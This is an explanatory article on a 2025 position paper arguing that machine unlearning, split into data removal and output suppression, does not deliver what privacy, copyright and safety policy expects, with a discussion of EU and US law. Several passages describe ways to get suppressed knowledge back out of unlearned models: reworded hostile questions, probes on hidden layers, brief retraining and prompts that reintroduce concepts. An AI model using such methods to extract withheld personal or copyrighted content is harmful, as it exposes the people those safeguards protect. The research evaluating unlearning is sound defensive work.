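# "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think": a critique of unlearning as a policy tool

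## What does the paper claim, and what does it mean by unlearning?

Machine unlearning refers to methods that aim to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained AI model or, in a newer and wider use of the term, to keep chosen content out of the model's outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue that achieving one of these goals does not achieve the other, and that neither gives policymakers what they expect for privacy, copyright or safety. They want researchers and regulators to treat unlearning as one tool among many and to test each method against the particular law or policy at stake.

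The paper has 37 authors, including machine learning researchers, lawyers and policy specialists from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Stanford University and elsewhere. Two of them, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Nicolas Papernot, had earlier helped design one of the best-known methods for removing data with little computation, so the critique comes partly from inside the field.

The paper grew out of the workshops of GenLaw, a center that brings computer scientists together with legal scholars and civil society groups. GenLaw's *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* lists contributors from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several law schools. The idea for the paper came up among the organizers of a later workshop on evaluating generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), held at Georgetown University's law school in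 Washington on April 15, 2024. The guests included engineers, policymakers, lawyers and civil rights advocates, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Convenes Experts in Evaluating Generative AI*. Katherine Lee, the paper's last author, described an inflection point in the introduction, according to the live notes in Grimmelmann's *GenLaw DC Workshop* (2024). She pointed to the many models competing in evaluations, and to an executive order, privacy legislation and a disclosure bill for generative AI.

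### Why a model is not a database

The models at issue are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts with random parameter values. The training program runs some examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors are small. A useful model generalizes, which means the patterns it learned from the training data also work on inputs that weren't in the data. Models also memorize part of their training data almost exactly.

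A record is easy to delete from a database because it has its own place there, but a trained model doesn't store each example separately. Each update to the parameters builds on all the earlier ones, so one example affects every later update. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) add in *Machine Unlearning* that no efficient function measures how much a single example changed the parameters, so nobody can subtract the change afterwards. Anyone who can find an example in the training dataset, however, can delete it as they would from a database, provided they do so before training begins.

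### From erasure to suppression

The legal motive for unlearning came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union passed in 2016 and which took effect in 2018. It gives individuals a right to have organizations erase their personal data, often called the right to be forgotten. How far that right extends to trained models is contested. The technical difficulty is that deleting someone's record from storage does not change a model already trained on it.

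*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang with introducing the concept. Their learning algorithm worked from a small set of sums over the data, not from individual examples. To unlearn an example, one corrects the sums. This works when the algorithm's queries to the data follow an order fixed in advance. In a neural network, each training step depends on the results of the previous ones, so the method breaks down unless there are few steps, as Bourtoule and colleagues pointed out.

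Bourtoule and colleagues also gave the strict definition that much of the removal work relies on. Training involves chance, so running the same procedure on the same dataset could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Under this definition, unlearning succeeds when training with a person's data and then unlearning it gives a probability distribution over models identical to that from training without the data.

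Differential privacy, a technique that caps how much any single example can change a model, does not meet this definition, because the cap must be above zero for the model to learn anything. The definition also means that nobody can confirm a deletion just by inspecting the parameters, since different datasets can produce the same parameters and the same dataset can produce different ones. Assurance has to come from the training procedure and from evidence that the developer followed it.

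All this concerned models that sort inputs into categories. Such a model returns a label, and a label rarely reveals much about a person. A generative model can print the phone number. Someone who wants their data out of it will usually also want it to stop producing the data, and so the goal of unlearning widened. Cooper and colleagues separate the two halves:

- *Removal* means making sure that chosen training data had no influence on the model's parameters.
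- *Suppression* means making chosen content less likely to reach the user, whether or not the model still encodes it.

Deleting one photograph of Spiderman from the training data is removal, whereas stopping an image generator from drawing Spiderman is suppression. Most unlearning methods for generative AI are now meant for suppression requests.

Research on unlearning grew as its goal widened. Cooper and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers on unlearning or model forgetting and found 810 up to December 4, 2024, the oldest from 1997. Of these, 428 were from 2024, more than from all earlier years combined. Only 106 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. Some papers may discuss the law only in the body, so 106 is a lower bound, but the count is consistent with motives that have spread well beyond data protection.

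### Methods for removal

The most direct method is *retraining from scratch*, which means deleting the chosen data from the dataset and training a new model on what remains. Researchers often call it the "gold standard" because data that were never in the training run cannot have influenced the model's parameters. Repeating the whole training run for each deletion is often too expensive for today's largest models. Cooper and colleagues keep the quotation marks around "gold standard" because retraining removes only the data that someone has found and deleted, and doesn't guarantee what the new model will or won't produce.

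*Structural removal* brings the cost down by planning for deletion before training starts. The version by Bourtoule and colleagues goes by the name SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data into separate parts ("shards"), with each example in one part only, and trains a separate model on each part. The models exchange nothing during training.
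2. Within each part the data enter training in slices, and the developer saves the parameters before each new slice.
3. To answer a query, all the models give a prediction and the majority wins.
4. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the part and the slice that hold the example, goes back to the parameters saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there.

None of the other models was trained on the example, so the result carries the same guarantee as retraining from scratch. Many papers therefore call this "exact unlearning". Cooper and colleagues avoid the term because readers could think the method can exactly unlearn anything, when it applies only to specific training data.

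How much work this saves depends on how many deletion requests come in. Suppose a developer has split the data into 20 equal parts. One deletion means retraining on one part, a twentieth of the data. If 20 requests arrive together, scattered at random, each has a 0.95 probability of missing any given part, so all 20 miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The developer should then expect to retrain on 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8 parts, nearly two thirds of the data. With 60 requests, the expected number rises to about 19 of the 20 parts, which saves very little work.

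Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that deleting a batch of K examples from N examples split into S parts requires retraining on about N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K examples. They report that splitting the data saves time only while there are fewer than three times as many requests as parts. Slices reduce the expected work within a part further, but by at most a third for a single request.

They split the training data into 20 parts of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, processing 8 deletions was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers, processing 18 deletions was 2.45 times faster, with an accuracy loss of less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five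 guesses fell by 19.45 points. Accuracy fell because each small model got too few examples of each category.

These deletions amount to only about 0.003 percent of each dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues defended the range by citing evidence that real requests are even rarer, roughly one per million records.

They could recover most of the lost accuracy by starting each small model from one already trained on public data. In a test that split the data into ten parts, the gap in top-five accuracy shrank to less than a percentage point. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the public data, which is the same weakness they criticize in a rival method. This would be a serious limitation for a large language model, because the disputed material tends to be in the web text used in its first and largest stage of training.

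Cooper and colleagues give two further reasons why structural removal has not carried over to generative AI. A developer has to build it in from the beginning, so it cannot help with an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3, and it remains very expensive at the scale of current systems. Work on it continues in the older setting. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for instance, starts from a convolutional network, a standard design for classifying images, and extends SISA step by step so that a developer can delete a whole category without retraining everything.

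*Approximate removal* gives up the exact guarantee. The developer changes the trained model's parameters directly, using an algorithm proven to produce a model similar, by some mathematical measure, to one retrained without the data. Bourtoule and colleagues describe an early method that makes a single corrective step calculated from the model's error function, then adds random noise to hide any remaining trace of the example. They judged it effective for simple models such as linear regression.

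Approximate removal gives a probabilistic guarantee that holds only under the assumptions of its proof. When a real model violates those assumptions, the method may still work tolerably well, but the evidence for that must come from experiments rather than the proof. Like structural removal, approximate removal takes a great deal of computation on models as large as those now in use.

### Methods for suppression

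Suppression starts from a different place. The contested data stay in the training set, and nobody tries to guarantee that they had no influence.

One family of methods *changes the model*. A developer can train it further, for example by reinforcement learning that rewards acceptable answers and penalizes unwanted ones, or can edit selected parameters to alter what the model produces on a given subject. These methods take far fewer resources than retraining from scratch, and they can target things that appear in no single training example. They make the unwanted output less likely but cannot guarantee that the model will never produce it, because the link between parameters and outputs is hard to trace and sometimes impossible to determine.

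The other family leaves the model unchanged and adds filters around it. An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a user asks for the molecular formula of the smallpox virus, the model generates it, and the filter recognizes the formula and withholds it. An input filter would have stopped the question before it reached the model. Filters don't require retraining the model, but they are often machine learning models themselves, and they sometimes block acceptable content or miss content they should block. Because filters are part of the surrounding system, they aren't included when a company releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, and each developer who builds on the model has to supply new ones.

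Cooper and colleagues say that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and looks more like alignment, the general effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The distinction matters because if a company announces that its model has "unlearned" someone's personal data, a regulator can't tell from the word alone whether the company retrained the model or put a filter in front of it.

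### What there is to unlearn

The two groups of methods also differ in what they can reach. Cooper and colleagues distinguish three targets.

*Observed information* is data that the developer explicitly presented to the model in training. If the training set contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", that sentence is observed information. The number by itself also counts, as does the set of all training examples that mention Susan.

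*Latent information* is information that someone can derive from the trained model even though it appears in no training example. Suppose one example states that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday, and another states that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Someone could infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no example states it. The inference may be wrong, since Carlos might join by video call.

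*Higher-order concepts* are larger combinations of the other two that appear as coherent knowledge or skill. The paper's examples include Spiderman, Marie Curie, Cubism, gravity and the ability to reason mathematically. Cooper and colleagues admit that the border between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary, and they don't try to draw it. They include the category because other researchers claim to unlearn such concepts.

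Removal works directly only on observed information, because a developer can delete only what is in the dataset. In the birthday example, deleting either sentence would break the inference about Carlos. But neither sentence is objectionable by itself, and in a dataset of billions of documents nobody could list every combination that points to Philadelphia. For "Spiderman" or "mathematical reasoning", it isn't clear what would belong on the list. Suppression can aim at all three targets, with varying success, which partly explains why it has become the main approach in generative AI.

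### What the revision changed

The paper first appeared in December 2024 and was revised in October 2025. The NeurIPS machine learning conference published it in its 2025 position paper track. Kevin Klyman, a policy researcher, and Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar who was thanked in the first version for her comments, joined as authors for the revision. The revision also moved the definitions of the three targets from the body of the paper to an appendix.

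The paper's list of "mismatches", its word for gaps between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do, grew from four in the 2024 version to five. The new mismatch is that suppression can block too much. A method that blocks images resembling Spiderman may also block parodies, which copyright law can permit, and other superheroes in similar colors. The 2024 version had already warned judges about side effects on unrelated content, but it did not list this problem as a separate mismatch.

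## Why does removing data not control outputs, and suppressing outputs not remove data?

Cooper and colleagues derive all five mismatches from the difference between removal and suppression. Their argument is almost entirely conceptual, but other researchers have run experiments that test parts of it.

### Suppression does not replace removal

Suppressed information that stays in the model's parameters can still influence answers or come out in full. Changing only the model's answers would probably not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove certain data from its training set, but it might satisfy a law that concerns only what users see. Cooper and colleagues add that it may matter whether the information comes out in ordinary use or only when someone deliberately attacks the model.

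In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how easily suppressed facts can be recovered. They used TOFU, a standard test set with biographies of 200 fictional authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on all 4,000 pairs, then applied six unlearning methods to make it forget some of the authors. Four methods change the model's parameters, and two only add material to the prompt.

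The usual measure of success on TOFU is a score called *forget quality*. Researchers calculate it as follows:

1. They train a reference model on the same data without the authors in the forget set.
2. For each question about those authors, they compare the probability a model assigns to the correct answer with the probability it assigns to several wrong ones. They do this for both the unlearned model and the reference model.
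3. They run a statistical test on the two sets of ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.

A score near 1 means the test detected no difference between the two models. That is weaker than showing they are alike, particularly when there are few questions.

Three of the four methods that change parameters scored between 0.919 and 0.999, whether the forget set held 2, 10 or 20 authors. The fourth scored between 0.466 and 0.765. The two prompt methods fell almost to zero with 20 authors.

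Gupta and colleagues then tested the four parameter-changing methods under hostile questioning, using the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second language model reworded and reframed each question, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Recovery rates ranged from 72.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. The method with a forget quality of 0.999 had a recovery rate of 74.7%.

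These rates probably overstate how much survived. Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that never saw the facts, although they needed such a model to calculate forget quality and could have asked it the same questions. Some answers are easy to guess. In their main example, the unlearned model correctly stated that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The grading was also unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and found that the grader had counted two false answers as leaks and missed a real one. One of the false answers gave the author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but in the biography they are a florist and a game developer.

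Still, one unlearned model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his writing. Nobody would guess that sentence, so some of the facts clearly survived, but it is hard to say how many without the missing comparison. Yoon, Jun and No point out in *Position* (2026) that a model retrained without the data may still give partly correct answers, so a recovery rate of zero is the wrong target.

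Forget quality compares probabilities for fixed answers, whereas the recovery rate is based on grading what the model writes. Some of the gap between the two scores may come from this difference rather than from the hostile wording.

### Removal does not guarantee suppression

A model that has learned what phone numbers look like could produce a particular number even after the developer deleted every document containing it. An image generator trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something very close to him from related material. Cooper and colleagues accept that removal may make such outputs less likely, but argue that it can't rule them out.

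It is also unclear what the developer should delete. If it deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman it can find, photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes will remain in the data. If it deletes everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human figure, the model will probably be unable to draw Spiderman or many other things. Someone has to decide how much to delete between these extremes, and any choice will remove too little or too much.

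This makes retraining from scratch an unclear baseline. Researchers often judge methods that need less compute by how closely the result resembles a retrained model. But each choice of what to delete produces a different retrained model, so a method's rating could depend on which one it is compared with.

Yoon and colleagues accept the distinction between removal and suppression but defend the baseline. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where someone has specified an exact forget set. Let Θ′ be the model after unlearning and Θ_R a model retrained without that set. The strict definition by Bourtoule and colleagues requires the two to have identical probability distributions, whereas Yoon and colleagues also accept distributions that are close:

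Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ,

where L stands for the probability distribution of a model, Dist is some measure of distance between distributions, and τ is the largest distance allowed. On this view, retraining is a perfectly clear baseline once the forget set is fixed. "Forget Spiderman" isn't an unlearning request at all, but a request to control behavior according to some policy.

That clears up the terminology and would make research claims easier to compare. It doesn't help a court or company that wants Spiderman removed, because someone still has to decide what counts as Spiderman. The disagreement is mostly about whether the ambiguity comes from the baseline or the request.

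In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show that this choice can have serious consequences. All seven authors also co-wrote the critique, so this isn't independent support, but it is a rare experiment that retrained models. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training text and trained new models from scratch.

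Deleting only exact copies removed about 0.05% of the training text, and the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with one of the passages. It removed about 31% of the training text, and the new models still completed about 1% of the passages.

Most of the deleted text that the models still produced was dull. One website about family names, for instance, uses the same sentences for every surname, so deleting one page leaves thousands of near copies. Under the strictest filter, the remaining text was mainly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the reproduced text and found near copies of every item in the training data. They found no case of a model creatively composing a deleted passage. The experiment is therefore much better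 evidence for the boundary problem than for the idea that models reinvent what developers delete, at least for models of this size.

In a second experiment, they took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and trained models on garbled versions, for example with many tokens replaced at random. The garbled versions shared no long run of tokens with the originals, but some models learned to complete the originals. A developer who searches for matching text could miss data like this.

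Individual facts raise a similar problem. A model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still confirm that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this for methods that change an existing model rather than retrain it. For each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they took 200 real facts from a public database, and they applied five unlearning methods in 40 configurations overall. They then asked each model about related facts, and another language model rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target fact from the ones it confirmed. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating, so 1 means that unlearning made the facts impossible to infer.

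Counting related facts cut the effectiveness score by at least 20% in most configurations, and by more than 30% in over half. Many of these were large percentage cuts to scores that were already low. In 23 of the 40 configurations, the score was below 0.2 even when the researchers counted only the target fact. Some of the inferences are also weak. In one example, a model still confirmed that an architecture firm was known for a property company, and that the company owned an office complex in Toronto. The rater inferred that the firm had designed the complex, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't follow from those facts.

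### A model is not its outputs

Researchers usually test unlearning by prompting the model and checking what it writes, not by examining its parameters. A good result may show only that the model no longer expresses what it has learned.

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers to the next, and a final step turns the last list into probabilities for the next token. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that this final step can hide information that the layers keep. The final step gives every possible token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Suppose a fact shifts the last list in a direction that raises every score by the same amount. The output doesn't change, but anyone who reads the list directly can still see the shift.

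Let ε measure how far the final step is from this extreme case, and let μ_S be the average position along that direction for a given fact. Under the proof's assumptions, the information about S in the next token is at most

ε² Var(μ_S),

where Var is the variance. The information about S in R is at least

½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²),

where N(μ_S) is a measure of how widely the positions vary between facts and τ² is here the variance of the random noise along the same direction. The first quantity shrinks to zero with ε. The second doesn't contain ε, so the information can stay in R however little reaches the output.

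The proof shows only that this can happen. To see whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder on each layer of several unlearned models, using 80% of the target questions, and tested the decoders on the rest. One question, about a news article, was what year Elton John had his stag party. After unlearning, one model answered 2004, but the decoder on an earlier layer gave the correct answer, 2005.

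They also briefly trained the unlearned models further on a small part of the forget set. One method had cut the score for word-for-word recall of news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, and the extra training raised it back to 41.5. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method that trains the model to defeat such decoders, and with it the score rose only to 26.8. This suggests that developers can reduce the hidden traces but not eliminate them. But the decoders and the extra training both used part of the forget set, so some of the recovery may come from that data rather than from hidden traces. The main text gives no results for a model that never saw the material, so it is unclear how much.

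*Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar pattern in code models with about 7 billion parameters. The models had learned outdated software library commands in their original training, and four unlearning methods suppressed these commands. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still tell outdated commands from current ones about as well as before, and a little further training made the models suggest the old commands again. The classifier result is ambiguous by itself, because a model might use this distinction to avoid outdated commands. The return of the old suggestions is better evidence that the unlearning was shallow.

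Outputs also depend on what the user types. Cooper and colleagues imagine that a developer retrains a model without any of one woman's data. A user then enters public details about her, such as her address, and the model infers her health status from what it learned about similar people.

An example shows why deleting her record doesn't help. Suppose the training data include 1,000 people with a similar background, and 900 of them, including her, have a certain condition. The estimated probability that she has it is 900/1,000 = 0.9. After the developer deletes her record, it is 899/999 ≈ 0.8999. To lower the estimate to 0.5, the developer would have to delete the records of 800 of the 900 people with the condition. A language model doesn't explicitly calculate this fraction, but it can learn the same regularity, and it would make the same guess about her even if her record had never been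 in the data.

The user can even put the deleted knowledge back. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to perform a new task described in the prompt. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again.

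Even retraining from scratch would not prevent this, because a model never trained on tigers can also use the definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need filters to stop users from reintroducing the knowledge, and that these filters also have limits.

Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments, and their argument applies better to some kinds of information than others. Someone who can describe a tiger can restore the concept, but nobody can restore a deleted phone number without already knowing it. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave out privacy, but Cooper and colleagues still relate ununlearning to the health example. In both cases the prompt supplies what the model needs, but in the health example the user supplies only public details, and the sensitive part comes from the model.

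### A model is not the use of its outputs

Even if a developer could control everything a model generates, people could still use harmless outputs to cause harm. Cooper and colleagues compare this with software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, where a magistrate decides how to use the score when ruling on bail. To prevent every harmful use, a developer would have to anticipate what people will do with outputs in an unlimited number of situations.

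Cooper and colleagues themselves call this point obvious. It applies equally to filters and any other control inside an AI system, so it isn't a particular weakness of unlearning. It only challenges those who expect unlearning to prevent misuse by itself.

### Unlearning has side effects

Deleting or suppressing one thing often changes others, and developers can't reliably predict which. Wei and colleagues measured this by asking their models about 2,000 facts close to the targets but unrelated to the inferences they were testing. In one configuration, unlearning scored 0.959 out of 1 on the target facts alone, but only 14.5% of the model's answers about the neighboring facts stayed the same. The model's scores on standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly moved, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

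The damage isn't inevitable. Another configuration scored 0.690 on the target facts, and 0.585 when the researchers counted related facts, while 93.6% of the neighboring answers stayed the same. But no method consistently achieved a good balance. Wei and colleagues also found that models that kept their neighboring knowledge tended to keep the facts that supported the target too. The second and fifth mismatches are therefore in tension, because deleting more of what supports a fact makes it harder to infer but also damages more of the neighboring knowledge.

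### Objections to the argument

Much of the paper's case is that unlearning can't guarantee a result. That holds even if failures are rare, but for many decisions the failure rate matters more than a guarantee. The experiments by Liu and colleagues look more favorable to removal when judged by failure rate. After deleting only exact copies, the new models no longer completed at least 60% of the passages. With the strictest filter this rose to about 99%, although that filter removed a lot of training text.

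Cooper and colleagues don't deny that an imperfect method can lower risk. They expect some courts and regulators to accept reasonable efforts, and they grant that unlearning may have limited benefits. So this objection is a good reply to the paper's title but a weaker one to its text.

It is also unclear how far the experiments apply to commercial systems. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single small model on invented biographies, and that real requests may involve information that appears in many places and contexts. That could well make real information harder to unlearn. The work by Wei and colleagues and the research on code models used knowledge from the models' original training and also found that targeted knowledge persisted, but those models were small too.

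Commercial services usually put filters around their models, which could block some of the hostile questions. The tests that involve further training are most relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

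## Can unlearning satisfy privacy and copyright law?

How much these failures matter legally depends on what the law requires. Cooper and colleagues examine this question for privacy law and U.S. copyright law. European regulators and courts have also taken positions, and they differ on what they require.

### Three kinds of privacy request

Cooper and colleagues find three goals behind privacy requests:

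- deleting a person's data from the training set
- suppressing outputs that repeat or resemble that data
- suppressing inferences about the person that the model draws from what it learned about others.

Removing a person's data can be enough by itself when they complain that a company trained on it without consent, because retraining without the data ends that use. The new model's outputs might still include guesses about the person, as in the earlier health example, but that may not matter legally if the company had proper consent for the remaining data and for what the user typed. An output filter would not fix the missing consent.

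If someone complains that a chatbot gives out their phone number, retraining the model without the number might not stop it from producing the number. The developer would need to suppress the number in the model's outputs, perhaps as well as removing it from the training data. If a system has inferred someone's illness and saved it as a record, the operator can delete the record. But suppression is more suitable when the model is merely capable of the inference, because there is no record to delete.

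Deletion laws tend to assume that a company can find the data, for instance because it belongs to a user account. But developers rarely organize training sets by person. To delete someone's photographs from an image dataset, developers would have to search with machine learning tools that make mistakes. They would also have to decide whether the request covers family photographs, or pictures in which the person appears only in the background.

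In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French data protection authority CNIL accepts that developers often can't identify people in their datasets, and doesn't require them to retain identifying data just for this purpose. People can help by supplying a username, a picture or the address of a web page. A language model developer may also ask them for the prompts that reveal their data. This is practical, but it leaves much of the work to the person complaining, who must already suspect that the model memorized something.

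Deadlines add to the difficulty. Cooper and colleagues write that California gives businesses 45 business days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90 business days. This looks like a mistake, because the statute, as reproduced in Proteus-Cyber's *CPRA 1798.130*, allows 45 days from a verifiable request plus one 45-day extension, and doesn't mention business days. The maximum is therefore about 13 weeks, not 18. The error may come from a separate deadline of 10 business days for confirming receipt, which the law firm Fisher Phillips describes.

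California's right to deletion may also cover little of the data used to train a large model. According to the text in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, the right applies to personal information that the business "has collected from the consumer". Read literally, this wording includes what someone typed into a chatbot but not what the developer copied from another person's website.

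### Hiding information without deleting it

European law has a precedent for suppression in the rules for search engines. In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognized a duty to remove certain links from search results on request (Rucz 2019, *Court of Justice of the European Union*). The linked page can stay online.

Cooper and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling, *Google v CNIL*, for the idea that suppression can be enough, but that case was mainly about where Google has to remove links to pages about a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 112/19* (2019) states that Google has to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all EU member states, but not from every version worldwide. Google also has to take measures that, in the judgment's words, "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in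 the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name.

Cooper and colleagues expect suppression in AI to face a similar test of reasonable or proportionate effort. Attempts to extract the suppressed information would provide the evidence. But the comparison with search is weak in one respect, because a search engine links to pages that other people publish, whereas an AI developer trained the model and could retrain it. If the model's parameters contain personal data, a developer who suppresses the output still holds that data.

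Suppression can also require the operator to keep the information that is supposed to be hidden. A filter that blocks Susan's phone number needs some way to recognize it. Facebook faced this problem when it asked people to upload their own intimate images so that it could find and remove copies posted without their consent.

CNIL prefers general rules to a "blacklist" of people who have objected. Under such a rule, software detects names and other personal data in the outputs and replaces them with pseudonyms. This needs no record of who objected, but it only suits systems that aren't meant to produce personal data. Where a list is unavoidable, CNIL wants the developer to secure it and check whether the filter reveals who is on it. Someone who notices that a chatbot won't discuss a particular person could conclude that this person was in the training data and objected.

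### What European regulators accept

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep data protection law consistent across Europe, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion sets a test for whether an AI model counts as anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. If the model passes and its operation involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that operation, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully.

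This test falls between removal and suppression as Cooper and colleagues define them. It is easier to meet than strict removal, because an anonymous model may still be influenced by someone's data. But it is harder to meet than ordinary suppression, because a model that refuses straightforward questions could still fail if determined users can recover the data. High recovery rates like those Gupta and colleagues found under hostile questioning would count against a developer if the tester could show that the answers weren't guesses. A filter also does little to help an open-weight model pass, because users download the model without it.

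Removal matters more once a regulator finds that a developer broke the law in training a model. The regulator can order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, as long as the order is proportionate. The EDPB says regulators may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by other means, such as retraining.

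A developer may process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't override. In its opinion, the EDPB lists output filters and unlearning techniques among the measures that could help tip this balance in the developer's favor. It warns that these measures are separate from those the law already requires, so a filter can't make up for a duty the developer has neglected. The EDPB therefore accepts either removal or suppression, depending on the legal question.

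In guidance dated 5 January 2026, CNIL calls retraining the most effective way to erase or correct data in a model and accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate. The developer must then show that the filter is effective and robust, which CNIL takes to mean that users can't circumvent it. If Cooper and colleagues are right that suppression is always imperfect, no filter is likely to meet this standard, taken literally.

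CNIL lets developers collect requests and retrain periodically instead of retraining for each one. Developers have one month to respond, or up to three if the requests are complex or numerous. They can use a filter until the next training run. They should then supply the updated model to their users and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

What a developer must do depends on the circumstances, as two of CNIL's examples show. In one, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that properly informs users about public figures. Since retraining is very expensive, the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, a model for insurance companies reveals how much one person received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. CNIL adds that if unlearning methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

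### Why software cannot apply copyright law

Copyright raises a different problem because what it protects is hard to define. In the United States, it covers a work's particular expression but not its facts or ideas. An output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to that expression, which courts judge using subjective tests that vary between kinds of work. Copying a color scheme may matter for one picture but not for another, so a method that suppresses copies of one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of a different one. Software can calculate how similar two images are, but no cutoff score matches the legal test.

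Fair use, the American defense that permits some copying, is even harder to automate because it depends on facts outside the image. Courts consider the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, among other things. The same picture of Mickey Mouse might be lawful in a parody and unlawful on merchandise, and the system that generates it usually can't determine how it will be used.

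Filters have the same retention problem for copyright as for privacy. To recognize Spiderman, a filter probably has to learn from pictures of him. A developer could therefore remove Spiderman from the image generator and still retain information about him in the filter.

Removal doesn't reliably solve the problem either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work under stated conditions. Its training set contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs that include him, for example from visits to Disney World. When Cooper and colleagues prompted the model with "Mickey Mouse", it produced an image that a court could find substantially similar to the character.

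The example shows that checking licenses is not enough, because a photographer can license a photograph without owning the rights to the character in it. The model could generate Mickey Mouse because he appeared in its training photographs. One image doesn't show how often models generate such images, and no court has ruled on this one.

### Could retraining prove who copied whom?

Retraining might also seem useful as evidence. In an American copyright case, the plaintiff has to prove copying, and a defendant who created something similar independently has not infringed. An AI company could retrain its model without the plaintiff's work. If the new model still produced a similar output, the company could argue that the work had not caused the original output.

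Cooper and colleagues reject this argument because the retrained model may have learned from other copies of the work, or from works based on it. The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues supports them, because models retrained without certain passages still completed those that had near copies in the data. A company that made the same argument about those passages would be wrong.

Conversely, a plaintiff could point out that the output disappeared after the model was retrained without the work. Cooper and colleagues find this somewhat more convincing but still flawed, because training involves chance. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that draws the disputed picture, whether or not the plaintiff's work is in the data. If an expert trains one model with the work and one without, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 probability that only the first draws the picture, which would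 make the work seem to be the cause even though it made no difference.

Experts could reduce this error by training many models of each kind and comparing how often the picture appears. This is possible in principle, but it would be extremely expensive for a large model. Other copies are a more serious problem. If near copies remain in the data, every run has the same flaw, so repeating the experiment doesn't help.

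### Does a model contain copies?

Cooper and colleagues leave aside whether a model's parameters can themselves be a copy of a work. The answer matters for unlearning because, if the parameters contain an unlawful copy, a filter only hides it.

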